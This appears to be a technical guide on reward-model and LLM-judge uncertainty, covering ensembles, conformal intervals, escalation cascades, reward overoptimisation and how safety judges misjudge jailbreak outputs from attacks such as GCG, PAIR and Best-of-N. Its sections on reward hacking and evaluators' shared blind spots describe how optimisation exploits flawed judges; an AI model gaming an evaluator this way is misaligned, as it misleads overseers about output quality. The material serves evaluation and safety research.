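interval = r ± β × u

where β is a chosen multiplier, often 2.

This calculation goes wrong if each head has its own zero, which Bradley-Terry training allows. Suppose three heads score two answers as follows:

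| | Answer A | Answer B | Lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Head 2 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Head 3 | −8 | −9 | 1 |

An ensemble of reward heads can appear uncertain about two answers even when every head gives answer A the same lead over answer B. Suppose each head scores A one point higher, which implies that people will prefer A 73% of the time, but the scores for A have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 10 across heads. Intervals of β = 2 standard deviations either side of the mean are then 2 ± 20 for A and 1 ± 20 for B, which overlap almost entirely. Subtracting each head's average score for the pair removes this spread, leaving 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B in every head. In *RewardUQ*, a training penalty on (r_A + r_B)² pushes each head towards such centred scores. A developer who only needs to compare two answers can instead calculate the spread of r_A − r_B across heads,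 which is zero in this example.

The heads' disagreement also depends partly on the training settings. *RewardUQ* uses another penalty to keep each head near its random starting point, because the heads might otherwise become too similar. A larger penalty generally leaves more spread, so the developer has to check the width of the resulting intervals against labels.

### Bayesian last layers

A Bayesian last layer gets its uncertainty from one head. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, r = θᵀz, where z is the embedding and θ the weights. Before training, the method assumes that each weight follows a normal distribution around zero. Training finds the most probable weights given the preference data, and a Laplace approximation then treats the remaining uncertainty about them as another normal distribution. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, the uncertainty of a score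 is:

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers in a training pair, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how strongly the method assumes small weights. H measures how much information the training pairs provide about each direction of the embedding.

With a single feature and λ = 1, H is 100 if the two answers differed by 1 on that feature in 99 training pairs. An answer with a value of 1 then has an uncertainty of 0.1. If the answers never differed on the feature, H is 1 and the same answer has an uncertainty of 1, ten times as large. The method uses only one head, so there are no separate constants to align.

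The exact Laplace formula gives less weight to pairs whose outcome was already predictable. *RewardUQ* leaves out these weights because recalculating them takes a lot of compute, and it multiplies the resulting uncertainty by 0.5 rather than 2. The width of the interval is therefore a tuning choice and doesn't correspond to a fixed level of confidence.

### The RewardUQ comparison

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compared an ensemble of 20 small heads and a Bayesian last layer with two methods that also adjust the base model. One trains eight sets of LoRA adapters, small additions to the network's layers. The other fine-tunes a language model whose probabilities imply a reward, then switches off random parts of its final embedding 20 times and measures how much the reward varies. The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and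 tested it on RewardBench.

They counted a prediction as confident if the intervals for the two answers didn't overlap. Their ranking score rewards confident predictions that are right and penalises confident ones that are wrong. With T right and F wrong predictions in total, of which CT and CF are confident:

ranking score = CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T)

For example, if a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, 40 of them confidently, and makes 2 confident mistakes among the other 20, its score is 40/84 − 2/36, or 0.42. With 10 confident mistakes, the score would be 0.20.

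The study also measured expected calibration error (ECE) and a separate calibration error for the bounds, which increases only when the true preference rate falls outside them. An evaluator could score perfectly on the second measure by always giving bounds of 0% and 100%, so the ranking score is needed to penalise intervals that are too wide to be useful.

The Bayesian layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it did worse than the ensemble of heads after training on UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets. Calibration differed little between the methods, with expected calibration error (ECE) typically below 0.10.

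The choice of base model mattered more. The ensemble of heads and the Bayesian layer, which both keep the base frozen, did much better with a model that Skywork had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs than with a general Qwen3 model. With the general model, the two methods that adjust the base did better. Larger models also helped, but with diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to those models' overconfidence. One ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a sharp rise in bound error.

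These results suggest that a developer should look for a good reward model to build on before choosing an uncertainty method. The study didn't test whether the estimates help in later uses, such as penalising uncertain rewards during training. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) found that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty estimates complement each other when used to choose which outputs people should label.

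### Intervals from past errors

Instead of asking an evaluator how sure it is, a developer can measure how wrong it has been. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) does this with split conformal prediction, which turns a judge's rating into an interval. In its simplest form:

1. Have people and the judge rate the same n outputs.
2. Calculate the absolute difference between the two ratings for each output, and sort the differences from smallest to largest.
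3. For coverage of 1 − α, take the difference in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and call it q.
4. Report each new rating as the judge's score ± q.

With 99 labelled outputs and a target of 90%, q is the 90th smallest difference between the judge's score and the human rating. If q is 1.5 points, a judge's score of 7 becomes an interval from 5.5 to 8.5. The interval will contain the human rating at least 90% of the time, however biased the judge is, because a worse judge gets a wider interval. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) extends the method to several judges.

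The guarantee requires the new outputs to come from the same source as the labelled ones. It also applies only to average coverage over all outputs. If the intervals contain the human rating for 97.5% of easy outputs and 60% of hard ones, and a fifth of the outputs are hard, the overall coverage is still 90%.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge or a person

For pairwise verdicts, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, proposed accepting a judge's choice only when its confidence is above a threshold λ. Their method chooses λ so that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the labelled sample:

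P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

The developer starts with a threshold near 1 and counts how often the accepted verdicts disagree with the human labels. The developer uses this count to calculate an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate, then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the bound exceeds α.

Suppose both α and δ are 10%. At one threshold, the judge accepts 200 labelled pairs and disagrees with people on 10. The observed disagreement rate is 5% and the upper bound is about 7.6%, which is below α, so the threshold is safe. At a lower threshold, the judge accepts 300 pairs and disagrees on 27. The observed rate is 9%, but the upper bound is about 11.5%, which is above α, so the developer keeps the higher threshold.

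If a judge's confidence in a pair is below the threshold, the pair goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold, and anything the last judge can't decide can go to a person. Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo in that order. On Chatbot Arena data with a target of 85% agreement, the cascade decided 63.2% of pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits. When they treated GPT-4's confidence as the actual probability of agreement and accepted everything at 85% or above, only 0.1% of the splits met the target.

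The guarantee holds for any confidence measure, but a poor one leaves more pairs undecided. Jung and colleagues therefore ran the judge five times, each time with five examples of preferences from a different human annotator, and averaged the probabilities. This cut GPT-4-turbo's ECE on one dataset from 21.7 points to 9.5. Using random labels on the same examples cut it to 11.3, so most of the gain there seems to have come from varying the prompt rather than imitating real people. The five runs made the cascade 2.8 times as expensive as a single GPT-4 call per pair. With one run, it cost about a third less than that single call and still decided 60.9% of pairs.

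A developer shouldn't report a win rate from the decided pairs alone, because leaving out the undecided pairs changes what the win rate measures. People agreed with one another 82% of the time on the pairs the cascade left undecided, compared with 90% on the others.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled pairs and the new pairs are independent draws from the same distribution, so it can fail when the distribution shifts. If a new model's wrong answers are more persuasive, the judge may accept many of them with enough confidence to pass the old threshold. Jung and colleagues tested a mild shift by using different models for the labelled and test pairs, and still met the target more than 90% of the time. But both sets came from the same site and the same kind of user. Afrin and Shihab tested a larger shift, from one task to another. A developer needs new labels before relying on a threshold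 chosen on one task for another.

### Evaluators that share a blind spot

Repeated calls, ensembles and panels all use agreement as a measure of confidence, but an error that every member shares doesn't widen the spread of their scores. Heads on one frozen base are especially prone to shared errors, because none of them can detect a fault that the embedding doesn't represent. Panels of separate models can share errors too, since even the unanimous verdicts of Kohli's judges were sometimes wrong.

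Escalating uncertain cases doesn't solve this problem, because the judges are confident in the mistakes they share. Suppose 2% of outputs contain a fault that no judge in the cascade recognises, and every judge passes those outputs with 99% confidence. None of them will reach a person. A guarantee of 90% agreement can still hold, because the missed faults fit within the 10% disagreement it allows.

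To find a fault in an evaluator's confident verdicts, people have to label a random sample of those verdicts as well as the doubtful ones. If the fault occurs in 2% of the confident verdicts, a sample of 50 will contain no example of it 36% of the time, and a sample of 150 will contain none 5% of the time. The labels will reveal the fault only if the labellers can recognise it.

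## What happens to errors when outputs are selected or trained on the score

A fault that an evaluator misses in 2% of outputs has little effect on an average score. It matters much more if a developer generates many outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, because outputs the evaluator overrates are more likely to win. Selection therefore turns the evaluator's variance into bias. Training on the scores has a similar effect, since the model learns to produce more of whatever scores well. With either method, pushing the score up far enough can make quality fall.

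### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose an output's score is its quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so the evaluator has no bias over all outputs. A developer generates 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

The scores have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the winner scores about 3.55. Its expected quality follows from:

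expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

The two variances are equal here, so the winner's expected quality is only 1.77. On average, the evaluator overrates the output the developer uses by 1.77 points. Selection still helps, but selecting with a perfect evaluator would have given an expected quality of 2.51.

If the errors come from randomness between calls, the developer can score the winner again and report only the new score, which has no bias. Averaging four calls per output before choosing is better, because it raises the winner's expected quality to 2.24. Neither method helps if the evaluator makes the same error on an output every time.

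The same thing happens when a developer picks the best of several models. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true pass rate of 70%, and the developer tests each on 500 separate questions. The highest score will be about 74%, and only a test on new questions will show that the version with that score is no better than the rest.

### How false positives accumulate

With pass-or-fail verdicts, a developer often lets a model keep trying until an attempt passes. Suppose the model can't solve a problem, and the evaluator wrongly passes 1% of its attempts, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes is:

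1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

After 300 attempts, it is 95%. Repeated attempts can inflate the measured success rate of attacks on a model's safeguards in the same way.

Wrongly passed attempts are a bigger problem on hard problems, where correct attempts are rare. An evaluator might pass every correct attempt and 1% of wrong ones. If a model solves an easy problem in half of its attempts, 99% of the passes are correct, but if it solves a hard problem in one attempt out of 1,000, only 9% are. An evaluator that worked well on ordinary problems can therefore pass mostly wrong answers on hard ones.

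The calculation holds only if the errors are independent. Suppose the evaluator always passes wrong answers to 1% of the problems and never passes wrong answers to the others. Its false positive rate on single attempts is still 1%, but after 100 attempts it has wrongly passed 1% of the unsolved problems instead of 63%. To find out which case applies, a developer needs human labels for several attempts at the same problem.

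### Systematic and rare large errors

An offset that is the same for every output doesn't affect which one is selected, but an error that depends on some feature of the output can. For example, if a judge scores long answers too highly, the selected answer will tend to be longer than average. If length is unrelated to quality, this bias reduces the benefit of selection, as random error does. If the features that a judge overrates also make answers worse, selection can reduce quality. When quality and error are jointly normal, this happens if their covariance is negative and larger in magnitude than the variance of quality.

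The shape of the error distribution matters as well as its variance. In the normal example, expected quality keeps rising as the number of candidates grows. It may not when errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

Consider a second invented evaluator that scores 999 outputs out of 1,000 perfectly. The remaining output has a flaw that adds 10 to its score, and all such outputs have an average quality of 0. The table compares the two evaluators:

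| Candidates | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's quality, normal errors | Winner's score, rare large errors | Winner's quality, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.62 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.22 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7.51 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 10.00 | 0.00 |

The second evaluator has an error variance of 0.1, a tenth of the first one's, and is the better choice for up to 100 candidates. With 10,000 candidates, a flawed output almost always scores highest, and the developer does about as well as by picking at random. Ordinary validation would probably not reveal the problem, because a random sample of 200 labelled outputs has an 82% chance of containing no flawed ones.

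### The 2022 experiments on overoptimisation

Overoptimisation is when quality rises and then falls as the score goes up. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how overoptimisation develops in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Doing this with human labels would have taken a very large number of them, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised answers for the proxy's score and checked them with the gold model.

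They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. In both cases, they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are the same. For best-of-n, the standard formula uses the natural logarithm:

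KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 100 answers gives a KL divergence of 3.6. With d for the square root of the divergence, the average gold scores closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the original model, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. The α term describes the initial gain, and the β term describes the loss that eventually outweighs it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the peak would come at d = 2.5, which is a divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 answers, with a gain of 1.25. Beyond that point, generating more answers would raise the proxy's score and lower the gold score.

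The best-of-n curve, chosen using data for up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable near the start of training because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the two terms reflect different kinds of error. Independent noise reduces the initial gain, as in the normal example, because selection partly favours answers that score well by chance. The later decline probably comes from distribution shift. For example, if the proxy has learned to reward length, optimisation will produce answers far longer than any in the proxy's training data.

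Optimizing against larger proxy reward models produced higher gold scores that declined less, and β fell smoothly as model size increased. More training data also helped, but models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on the same data four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but using four times as much data raised it substantially.

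When optimised, language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger model gained less because it started from better answers. The researchers tested only these two sizes, and warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating an evaluator.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so the same KL limit restricts reinforcement learning more. Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward during training. In these experiments, the penalty acted like stopping training early and didn't raise the gold score at a given KL divergence. The researchers noted that this result could depend on their training settings.

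The experiments are also limited because they use a gold model instead of a person. They measure how the proxy departs from the gold model, but not any faults in the gold model.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as:

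√(min(log M, K))

As in the selection problem above, the best of m independent normal draws lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different answers and, in this simplified model, provides no information about any others, so no method can do better than picking the best of those 2M. The KL limit should therefore grow with log M, because a stricter limit wastes information and a looser one risks overoptimisation.

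The researchers tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached with best-of-n, for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and the test couldn't distinguish it from the √(log M) curve. For the larger proxies trained on noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M.

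Either way, returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40%. The number of prompts also grew, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, so some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts.

A developer may also gain less than the curve suggests, because the study found each peak using the gold scores, which a developer doesn't have. The theory doesn't predict a decline, because it assumes a proxy whose score is the best possible estimate of quality given the data. Such a proxy lowers its estimates where it has little information, so optimising it never reduces expected quality. Ordinary reward models lack this property, and remedies for overoptimisation are meant to add it. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula on human preferences or by training a language model.

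### Combining the scores of several reward models

An ensemble of reward models can show where a score is uncertain, and a developer can use this to lower the reward for doubtful outputs. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. In this invented example, five models score two answers, and λ is 0.5:

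| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3.4 | 3 | 3.28 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 12 | 4.0 | 2 | −4.0 |

One model overrates answer B by enough that B wins on mean score. A wins under the other two rules, but both require the models' scores to have the same zero point.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model, as Gao and colleagues had, but in some runs they reversed 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement between people. Each ensemble had five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 answers, they found no overoptimisation with the ensemble's minimum or penalised mean, but the plain mean did overoptimise when the labels were noisy. At the largest n, the answers selected by ensembles had gold scores about 30% higher than those selected by a single proxy without label noise, and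 about 75% higher with it. Part of this gap arose because the single proxies' gold scores had peaked at a smaller n and then fallen, so a developer who stopped earlier with a single proxy would gain less from switching to an ensemble.

In reinforcement learning, using the minimum or the penalised mean of several reward models' scores reduced overoptimisation, but removed it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to remove it, which noticeably reduced the final gold score. An ensemble of four or five models gave most of the benefit.

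Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained the same language model five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data, but when picking the best of 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time.

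Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did best. In a summarisation test, the summaries they selected beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that shared one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model. The method of combining scores mostly made little difference, though the minimum did worse overall than the mean or the penalised mean.

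These win rates came from a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences as the ensembles. A separate LLM judge that was not trained on those preferences found more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning. An evaluator trained on the same data as the ensembles can share their errors and so fail to detect them.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found several faults that no ensemble prevented. After reinforcement learning on a helpfulness task, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Models trained to write high-quality summaries doubled the length of their summaries and copied more from the source. Models trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which made factual mistakes easier to avoid. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so disagreement between members could not be used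 to detect them.

The two studies are compatible. Coste and colleagues added label errors at random, and separately trained models may learn different things from them, so an ensemble can average some of the errors out. A preference for lists or length comes from the data or pretraining, so every model in the ensemble may learn it.

Averaging the scores of several reward models helps less when the models share errors. In the selection example, where each model's errors have a variance of 1, averaging five models with independent errors raises the expected quality of the highest-scoring of 100 outputs from 1.77 to 2.29. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, it rises only to 1.98, and adding more models cannot raise it above 2.05.

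Full ensembles also take a lot of compute. Ensembles whose members share a base model take less, but their members are more likely to make the same errors. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), which reviews these methods, ensembles that vary LoRA adapters resist overoptimisation better than those that vary only the final layer.

### Pessimistic and discounted rewards

A reward that falls as uncertainty rises is called pessimistic. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the three ensemble rules are versions of one formula. For K models with scores rᵢ:

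pessimistic reward = −b × log((1/K) Σ exp(−rᵢ/b))

The constant b sets the degree of caution. A very large b gives the mean, and a b close to zero gives the minimum. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2b, which is the penalised mean with λ = 1/(2b).

In the example with answers A and B, setting b to 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5. The full formula gives A a reward of 3.3 and B 2.2. The penalised mean gave B −4, although no model had scored it below 2. The penalty was excessive because one extreme score made the variance very large, and the normal approximation fails for scores this skewed.

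Hahami and colleagues still recommend the penalised mean for small ensembles, because five models are too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. But with five models, the variance estimate also has a typical error of about 71%, so the size of the penalty depends partly on chance. They also suggest taking b from the KL penalty that developers already use, which would leave one less setting to choose. This is convenient, but the derivation doesn't require the two to be equal, and the paper doesn't test the choice experimentally.

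Pessimism also works with best-of-n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each answer's score and picks the answer with the highest result. It is hard to find an estimate that rises when an answer is unlike those on which the reward model is accurate. The penalty can also reject an unusual answer that is better.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, shows how costly caution can be. The method divides an action's estimated value by a number that grows with uncertainty:

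adjusted value = estimated value / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

Here σ_m is the disagreement among value estimates, σ_h is the disagreement among simulated human annotators, and the other symbols set the strength of the discount. Singha tested the method on simulated robots and on small grids. In the grids, an agent could reach a goal worth 10 points or repeatedly visit "trap" squares that gave misleading rewards. Over 100 episodes on the largest grid, the method reduced trap visits by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274.

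The agent's average reward fell from about 166 to 1.2. Most of that drop was intended, since the baseline agent got its reward from the traps. But an agent that reliably reached the goal would have earned about 10 points per episode before any penalty for its steps, so this agent probably often failed to reach it. An agent that never moved would have avoided the traps completely.

Applying the formula to language models would require another change, because many reward model scores are negative. Dividing a negative score by a larger number brings it closer to zero, so greater uncertainty would raise the score of a bad answer. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty is safer.

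### New labels during optimisation

Penalties can't correct an error that the evaluator gives no sign of. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the underlying problem as making decisions with a wrong model, because a good fit to the preference data doesn't guarantee good results once the reward becomes a target. The developer needs human labels on the optimised outputs, which can show where quality stops rising and supply data for a new reward model.

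Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit of retraining. If a developer divides the optimisation into k equal steps in d and trains a new reward model before each step, the final gold score increases by:

βd log k

Four steps would add about 1.39βd, and sixteen would add twice as much. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same after each retraining and that the distances covered in each step can be summed. The researchers tested neither assumption. The formula also leaves the α term unchanged, so retraining would reduce the decline from distribution shift but not the loss from independent noise.

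Labels on optimised outputs are also more informative than labels on ordinary ones. In the example with rare large errors, about 10% of the winners from groups of 100 contain the flaw, compared with 0.1% of all outputs. A sample of 50 winners has a 99% chance of including at least one flawed output.

### When rewards are too similar to learn from

"Variance" also has another meaning in reinforcement learning. Reward variance is how much the scores differ between the outputs a language model produces for the same prompt. A reward model that gives the same score whenever it rescores an output can still have high reward variance, because different outputs can get different scores.

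Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that low reward variance slows training, even if the reward model ranks every pair of outputs correctly. A model with only two possible outputs illustrates the reason. Suppose it produces output A with probability p and output B otherwise. The gradient, which determines how strongly training pushes the model towards A, is:

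gradient = p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B)

reward variance = p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B)²

If p is 0.5 and A's reward is 1 point higher than B's, the gradient is 0.25. If the difference is only 0.01, the gradient is 0.0025. Accuracy is 100% in both cases, because it depends only on which output has the higher reward.

A reward model can have a wide range of scores and still separate a particular language model's outputs poorly. For example, it might give nonsense a very low score and all fluent answers nearly the same high one. This would be adequate for a weak language model that often writes nonsense, but a stronger model would learn very little from it. The best reward model can therefore differ from one language model to another. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 wouldn't necessarily help the stronger model, since developers usually rescale rewards to a standard range.

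For language models in general, Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. They also proved, for a simplified kind of model, that a perfectly accurate reward model can raise true quality more slowly than a very inaccurate one with higher reward variance. The proofs assume exact gradients, which real training only estimates, but the researchers report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some cases, training on a proxy with higher reward variance gave better results than training on the true reward.

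These results concern the speed of training, so they don't make accuracy unimportant. An inaccurate reward model with a large spread may raise quality quickly at first and then cause overoptimisation. Low spread doesn't affect best-of-n sampling, which uses only the ranking. Before reinforcement learning, a developer can check both spread and accuracy by generating several answers per prompt with the model to be trained. The developer then measures how much the rewards differ and has people judge whether the higher-scoring answers are better. The human check is necessary because errors can create spread. The rare flaw that adds 10 points raises reward variance by about 10%, and training on that reward would make the flaw more common.

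## Safety judges compared with human labels

To test a model's safeguards, testers try to elicit harmful output and report the attack success rate, which is the share of requests for which they succeed. A safety judge, which may be a safety classifier or an LLM judge, usually decides whether an attempt succeeded. A judge that agreed with people on ordinary outputs may do worse on outputs from these tests, because most attempts fail and the methods that elicit harm can also distort the text. A positive here is a harmful output, so sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that a judge identifies.

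### Four judges and 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety judges with human labels. The researchers drew 100 of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, and put them to four open models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-32B and a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. They elicited answers in five ways: direct prompting, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, PAIR and Best-of-N. The judges were Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier.

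People rated each output from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. They rated the model's willingness to comply, not whether its instructions would work, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and had a labelling service label another 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the assignments and found 95% agreement on whether the output was harmful.

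*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports some of its data inconsistently. It gives the total number of outputs as 6,642 in one place and 6,442 in another. The two batches add up to 6,642, which is also the figure in the abstract on the ICML website. The paper also describes 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, although 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. It also says that the number of outputs falls with each step up the scale. If so, the three harmful levels can't hold more than 60% of the outputs, so the harmful share must be 22%.

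For the main comparison, the researchers selected 2,746 outputs so that half were harmful for every combination of model and method, which means guessing would be right 50% of the time. Three of the judges had overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%. HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of the outputs that direct prompting elicited from Llama-3.1-8B, but on 58% of those from the larger Gemma. The 20 combinations average about 137 outputs each, so the accuracy for a single combination has a margin of about ±8 points. Differences between combinations are therefore uncertain, but overall accuracy is clearly low.

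Changing the threshold wouldn't make the judges reliable. On outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG, so its scores hardly separated harmful outputs from harmless ones. Judges were slightly more accurate on larger models' outputs, and their accuracy varied with the topic of the request.

### Why the sample was hard

One study concludes that safety judges perform only slightly better than a coin flip in adversarial tests. But people labelled only the outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already marked as harmful, because most attempts end in a refusal and labelling those would have used up the budget. This selection also removed most of the outputs that any judge would recognise as harmless.

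Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, and two judges each have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The first judge flags 90 harmful outputs and 90 harmless ones, and people label only those 180. The second judge makes mostly the same mistakes. Among those 180, it flags 85 of the harmful outputs and 70 of the harmless ones. Its accuracy is 58% on the labelled sample but 90% on all 1,000 outputs.

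If the second judge's mistakes had been independent of the first's, it would have been right on 90% of the sample too, so the selection alone doesn't explain the low accuracies. Either the four judges do badly on all outputs from these attacks, or they share many of StrongREJECT's false positives. The study gives some direct evidence of shared mistakes. When three of the judges were wrong about an output, the fourth was usually wrong too. Three of the four judges were right about only 17% to 30% of the outputs that the other three got wrong.

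Only 22% of the outputs StrongREJECT flagged were harmful according to the human labels. This precision depends on the mix of methods in the sample, which includes Best-of-N with up to 10,000 attempts per request. Nobody labelled the outputs StrongREJECT passed, so the labels can't show how much harm it missed.

### Corrected success rates and two new datasets

Testers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its outputs, so false positives accumulate over repeated attempts. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each success rate by the judge's precision. For example, an 80% success rate measured by a judge with 22% precision would become about 18%. In one comparison, the correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate of all the methods to the lowest.

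This calculation treats each request as if it had a single flagged output. If a request has five flagged outputs and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.78⁵, or 71%. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. This helps less when the judge makes the same mistake on every answer to a request. The correction also ignores harmful outputs that the judge missed, so it can only lower a success rate.

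ReliableBench, the first of the study's two datasets, keeps the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate. This raises their average accuracy from 57% to 70%, although a caption in the paper gives the starting figure as 53%. Some of the gain is probably luck, because the requests were selected by measured accuracy. With only a few dozen outputs per request, luck could account for several points. Removing difficult requests also narrows what the benchmark measures. The researchers suggest that subtle propaganda is harder to judge than explicit violence, so a model with weak safeguards against propaganda could look safer on the reduced set.

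The second dataset, JudgeStressTest, contains 971 outputs on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label. If the judges were independent and each 55% accurate, only about 660 of 2,746 outputs would meet this criterion, so the higher count is further evidence that the judges share mistakes. The dataset may also contain some mislabelled outputs, because a judge that is right about such an output is counted as wrong. If 5% of the labels in the balanced sample are wrong, mislabelled outputs could make up as much as 14% of the stress test.

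### Harm that judges miss

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with the majority vote of human labelers on 596 outputs from the set used to validate HarmBench's classifier. A dedicated classifier flagged 97.4% of the outputs that people had labeled harmful (its sensitivity), but its precision was 83.5%, meaning that people had not labeled the other 16.5% of its flagged outputs harmful.

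Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, found far more missed harm in Chinese. Their benchmark, C-SafeQA, starts from 538 risky queries. Applying 21 transformations produced another 8,877, and four models answered all of them. The table shows how seven safety classifiers did on the answers to the transformed queries:

| Judge | Sensitivity | Safe answers flagged | Accuracy |
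|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 82.7% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 45.4% | 6.8% | 83.6% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 33.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 82.1% |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 80.7% |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 82.1% |

Only about 20% of these answers were unsafe, so a judge that called everything safe would have an accuracy of about 80%. Six of the seven judges look respectable on accuracy, but NeMo Guard's is less than one percentage point above that baseline. The figures for Qwen3Guard count its "disputed" verdicts as safe. Counting them as unsafe raises its sensitivity to 60.2% and the share of safe answers it flags to 14.9%.

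Accuracy on the original queries is even less informative. Most judges disagreed with the reference labels on fewer than 8% of those answers in most categories, but only 39 of the 2,152 answers were unsafe. The researchers report that disagreement rose after transformation in 45 of 49 combinations of judge and category. Some of that rise occurred because a larger share of the answers was unsafe, so a judge that rarely flags answers had more chances to be wrong.

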